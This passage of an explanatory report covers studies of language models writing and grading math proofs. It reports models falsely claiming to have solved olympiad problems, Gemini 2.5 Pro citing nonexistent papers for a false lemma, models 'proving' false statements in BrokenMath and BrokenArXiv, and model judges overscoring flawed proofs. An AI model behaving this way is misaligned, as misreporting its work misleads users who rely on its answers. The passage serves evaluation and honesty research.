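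*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) again checked both the answer and the proof. It tested newer models on 382 final-answer problems, most of them from difficult proof contests, and counted a solution only if the answer was right and the justification complete. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 93.4%, GPT-5.4 on 86.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60.7%. These figures may be slightly too high, because when the researchers examined 200 solutions, most of the mistakes they found in their automatic check were proofs it had accepted despite an important missing step.

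GPT-5.4 judged the full proof in each of the same 200 solutions. Checking only the final answer gave the same verdict just 73% of the time. Also checking for completeness raised agreement to 91.5%. The best models now justify nearly all their answers on problems of this kind, but a right answer from an arbitrary model is still a poor guide to whether its proof is valid.

A model may leave out a justification that it could have supplied. When the prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* pushed strongly for short proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell by 31.7 percentage points. Models given this prompt tended to skip important steps or state them without proof. Similar omissions may explain part of o3's loss in 2025, if it could have supplied more of the argument than it wrote down.

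Two other papers from 2026 suggest that models find a whole proof much harder than its individual steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write logic proofs in a simple notation that a computer could check. In their proofs, models often made faulty inferences that they correctly rejected when shown them alone. *ProofGap* (2026) gave five models eight tries each at either a single missing step or the complete exercise it came from, also in a computer-checkable form. On definite and indefinite integrals, the models filled 72.5% to 92.5% of the missing steps. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed one of the 40 full exercises (2.5%), and the other three completed none. Writing for a proof checker is harder than writing for a human reader, so these scores are weak evidence about olympiad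 solutions in ordinary language. But they show that a model can be good at individual steps and still be unable to choose the right ones and join them into a proof.

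## Claiming to have solved problems that were not solved

In the first version of the study, Petrov and colleagues wrote that all six models "consistently claimed to have solved the problems", although none of the nearly 150 solutions earned full marks. In the later version, which covers eleven models and 264 attempts, they softened this to "almost always" and mentioned two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it had not found a proof.

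Neither version gives a count of false claims, and some cases are hard to classify. For example, Flash-Thinking ended its attempt at Problem 6 with the answer "Yes", which looks like a claim of success, but just before that it wrote that "further investigation is needed to construct the correct argument".

Petrov and colleagues contrast the models with human contestants, who they say usually know whether they have solved a problem. That is plausible, especially for students good enough to qualify for the USAMO, but the paper includes no data on it. To measure the difference, someone would have to ask contestants, before they saw their marks, which problems they thought they had solved.

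### Invented citations

Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes supported its claims by citing papers that don't seem to exist, including one with an emoji in its title. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 cited work that Petrov and colleagues could not find or verify.

In Problem 6, n people each give a score to every cupcake in a circle. Each person can divide the circle into n groups of neighboring cupcakes so that every group is worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the n people can share the cupcakes so that each receives a total of at least 1 by their own scoring.

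In the printed example, Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on a lemma that it called "a known result in fair division theory" and cited with authors, years and a lemma number. The lemma is Problem 6 without the condition that the groups consist of neighboring cupcakes. If it were true, Problem 6 would follow immediately.

But the lemma is false. Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang published counterexamples for three or more people in 2014. A reader who trusted the citation would have accepted a false theorem as well as the lack of a proof.

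Petrov and colleagues saw invented citations mostly where the model was struggling. They suspect that the habit comes from training with internet access, and that the model makes up a convincing reference when it can't look one up, but they did not test this. Invented citations are easier to catch than most errors in a proof, because a reader can search for the cited paper without following the mathematics.

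### Possible reasons for a false claim

A model may present a flawed proof as finished because it has not detected the flaw, or it may have detected the flaw and hidden it. It may also write something that looks like a proof because the prompt requires one. The olympiad prompt had no instructions for models that couldn't find a proof.

The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the graders did not see the models' working, every attempt used the same prompt, and nobody asked the models how confident they were. A few cases offer hints. Flash-Thinking wrote that its argument was incomplete, so it had clearly noticed the problem. And o3 made its two concessions under the standard prompt, so the prompt did not rule out an honest admission.

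Models sometimes give up in other settings too. Scientific American reported in 2026 that a basic language model faced with an unsolved problem will either call it too hard or invent a solution or citation. Companies and academics respond by having other models check the work and push the first model to keep trying. This may help the first model solve more problems, but if the checking is poor, the model could give false proofs where it would otherwise have admitted failure.

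### Davis and Marcus on giving up

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed the first results in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, a post on Marcus's Substack. They argued that the low scores were no disgrace, since many professional mathematicians would also have to work hard on these problems. They were much more worried that the models never recognized their failures. A user who receives a plausible answer may rely on it without checking it carefully enough to find the mistake. Davis and Marcus thought it was more important to get models to say "I give up" when they can't solve a problem than to get them to solve more olympiad problems.

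Davis and Marcus also described a case in which a false proof seems to have misled an expert. Lucas Nestler, an AI researcher, claimed that the results in "Proof or Bluff" were faked and posted a proof of Problem 2 by o3 as evidence. They found that the proof was invalid.

Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that better prompts would have produced better results. Davis and Marcus agreed that prompts can matter but said anyone making this claim should provide evidence, especially since the developers had already designed these models for complex reasoning. They added that most users are not experts in prompting, and that olympiad contestants don't need to be told to think hard. Their main reply was that Bryan's objection concerned how many problems the models could solve, and that they had seen no evidence that any prompt would make models admit failure.

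The last reply is the strongest, because a prompt could raise a model's score without making its remaining claims more reliable. But later experiments on false statements suggest that a prompt can also reduce false claims.

### Models as judges of proofs

If models can't recognize a bad proof even when marking is their only task, many of their false claims may be honest mistakes. Petrov and colleagues tested whether models can do this in 2025 by asking o3-mini and Claude 3.7 to mark the olympiad solutions. Each model received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of how to mark it. The table shows the average total out of 42.

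| Solutions by | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 23.8 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 17.1 | 0.9 |
| o1-pro | 19.3 | 21.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 1.5 |
| Flash-Thinking | 10.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while the human graders gave them 0.9. This was not favoritism, since it was about as generous to most of the other models and more generous to QwQ. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for the judges to interpret, and that Flash-Thinking lost points because it often put several attempts into one solution.

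These results make undetected errors a likely explanation for many of the false claims in 2025. Other explanations remain possible, because a model grading a finished solution doesn't see the working that produced it, and that working may have contained doubts.

By 2026, the best judge had become much more accurate. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares the marks that three models gave on the 2026 USAMO with the final scores after human review.

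| Solutions by | After human review (%) | GPT-5.4 as judge (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 74.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

GPT-5.4's marks were almost identical to the human reviewers'. But the reviewers worked after the automatic marking, so if they saw the models' marks, their own may have ended up closer to them as a result.

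Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both overscored their own solutions by about 11 or 12 percentage points. Again there is little sign that either judge favored its own solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 restored 22% of the points that its own solutions had lost and 23% of those that Gemini 3.1 Pro's had lost. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored 44% for its own solutions and 36% for Claude Opus 4.6's, a small difference for a contest with six problems.

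### Proofs of false statements

Another way to test for false claims is to ask for a proof that can't exist. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) did this with 504 false statements based on problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5-mini used each problem's original solution to write a false but plausible version. An IMO medalist then refined these versions and discarded any that were meaningless or too obviously false.

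One of them reverses Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, so that the task is to prove that the polynomial has no nonreal root. The polynomial x² + 1 with k = 1 is a counterexample. It has no divisor of degree 1 with real coefficients, so it meets the problem's condition automatically, but both of its roots are nonreal.

A language-model judge sorted the responses into four classes. The best responses disproved the false statement and recovered the original theorem. Some recovered the theorem without disproving the false statement, and others noticed the error without recovering the theorem. The worst offered a proof of the false statement. The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning uncritical acceptance of a user's mistake. The judge agreed with human labels on 95% of 250 sampled responses.

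The first column of figures below gives the share of all 504 false statements for which each model offered a proof, so lower is better. The last two columns cover only the 321 proof problems and split them by whether the model could solve the original version.

| Model | False statements "proved" (%) | Original problems solved (%) | "Proved" when original solved (%) | "Proved" when original unsolved (%) |
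|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0 | 58.2 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5 | 48.2 | 33.3 | 56.4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.0 | 51.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Grok 4 | 43.4 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 46.6 | 43.8 | 37.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 33.5 | 43.8 | 67.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1 | 37.6 | 55.6 | 83.5 |
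| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2 | 48.4 | 57.3 | 70.9 |

Most models were much more likely to offer a false proof when they couldn't solve the original problem. But even GPT-5 offered false proofs for about a fifth of the proof problems it could solve, so a lack of mathematical ability only partly explains them.

In another experiment, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model itself appeared to have proposed the false theorem, then asked it for a proof. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points, so deference to the user can't be the whole explanation either. A general tendency to supply whatever proof the user requests would fit both results.

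When Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev told models to check the statement before trying to prove it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34.1 percentage points. This partly answers Davis and Marcus, who had seen no evidence that prompts could help. But most of the improvement came from responses that solved the original problem without telling the user that the statement was wrong.

Other remedies lowered the rate less. Extra training on good responses lowered Qwen3-4B's rate from 55.6% to 51.0%, and having it repeatedly check and revise its solution lowered the rate to 43.1%. In another test, two Qwen3 models wrote 16 responses to each problem and stated their confidence in each. Choosing the response with the highest or lowest confidence made little difference to the rate, so stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a proof was false.

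BrokenArXiv, one of MathArena's 2026 benchmarks, extends the test to research mathematics. The MathArena team altered 87 statements from the abstracts of new papers, for example by reversing an implication. A model passes if it recognizes that the statement is false or says that it can't prove it.

| Model | BrokenArXiv (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 |
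| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored within 3 points of each other on the 2026 USAMO but 34 points apart on BrokenArXiv, so skill at writing proofs does not guarantee honesty about false statements. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate judge of olympiad proofs, yet it claimed to prove most of the false research statements. It may have been unable to find the errors in research-level arguments, or may not have checked for them.

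Offering a proof of a false statement is different from misjudging a proof of a true one. On the USAMO, the statements were true, so a model could discover its failure only by finding the gap in its own argument. A model can sometimes refute a false statement with a single counterexample, before writing any proof. It could therefore become good at rejecting false statements and still overrate its flawed proofs of true ones. The user also made no mistake in posing the USAMO problems, so sycophancy in the BrokenMath sense can't explain the false claims there.

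A third kind of test uses questions that have no proper answer. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 99 problems that they had rejected from a larger benchmark because the problems had contradictions, missing assumptions or no unique answer. A model must identify the flaw to earn credit, and a bare refusal counts as wrong. Averaged over three attempts per problem, GLM-5 scored highest at 49.5%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 43.8% and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, both at 43.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.6% and Qwen3-235B scored 2.7%.

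Some wrong responses may have been reasonable attempts to answer the question the writer intended, but a user would still need to know about the flaw. Scores on the flawed problems had little to do with problem-solving ability. GLM-5 scored higher on them than Gemini 3 Pro, but solved 9.6% of the benchmark's hard problems, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 30.4%.

More computation did not reliably help. When Son and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B a higher reasoning setting and a longer token limit, the share of hard problems it solved at least once in three tries rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the corresponding share for flawed problems fell from 60.6% to 55.6%.

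The published BrokenArXiv and Soohak scores date from May 2026 or earlier, so they don't show whether the models of autumn 2026 make fewer false claims.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Human experts don't have to check every step of a proof if a computer can do it. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can verify each step. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however confident the model sounds. Davis and Marcus pointed out that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that produces formal proofs, can fail to find a proof, but the checker will not accept an incorrect one.

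Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what the user intended. A mistranslated definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. In ArXivLean, MathArena's benchmark of 41 problems from recent papers, a language model translates each statement into Lean and a human expert checks the translation. A separate tool then checks that the model being tested has not used Lean's syntax to change the statement's meaning.

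In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for the best ArXivLean score, with seven problems solved each (17.1%). Gemini 3.1 Pro solved six. The models could run Lean code and search its libraries, but a single problem might require thousands of lines, often about mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of both the formalization and the mathematics.
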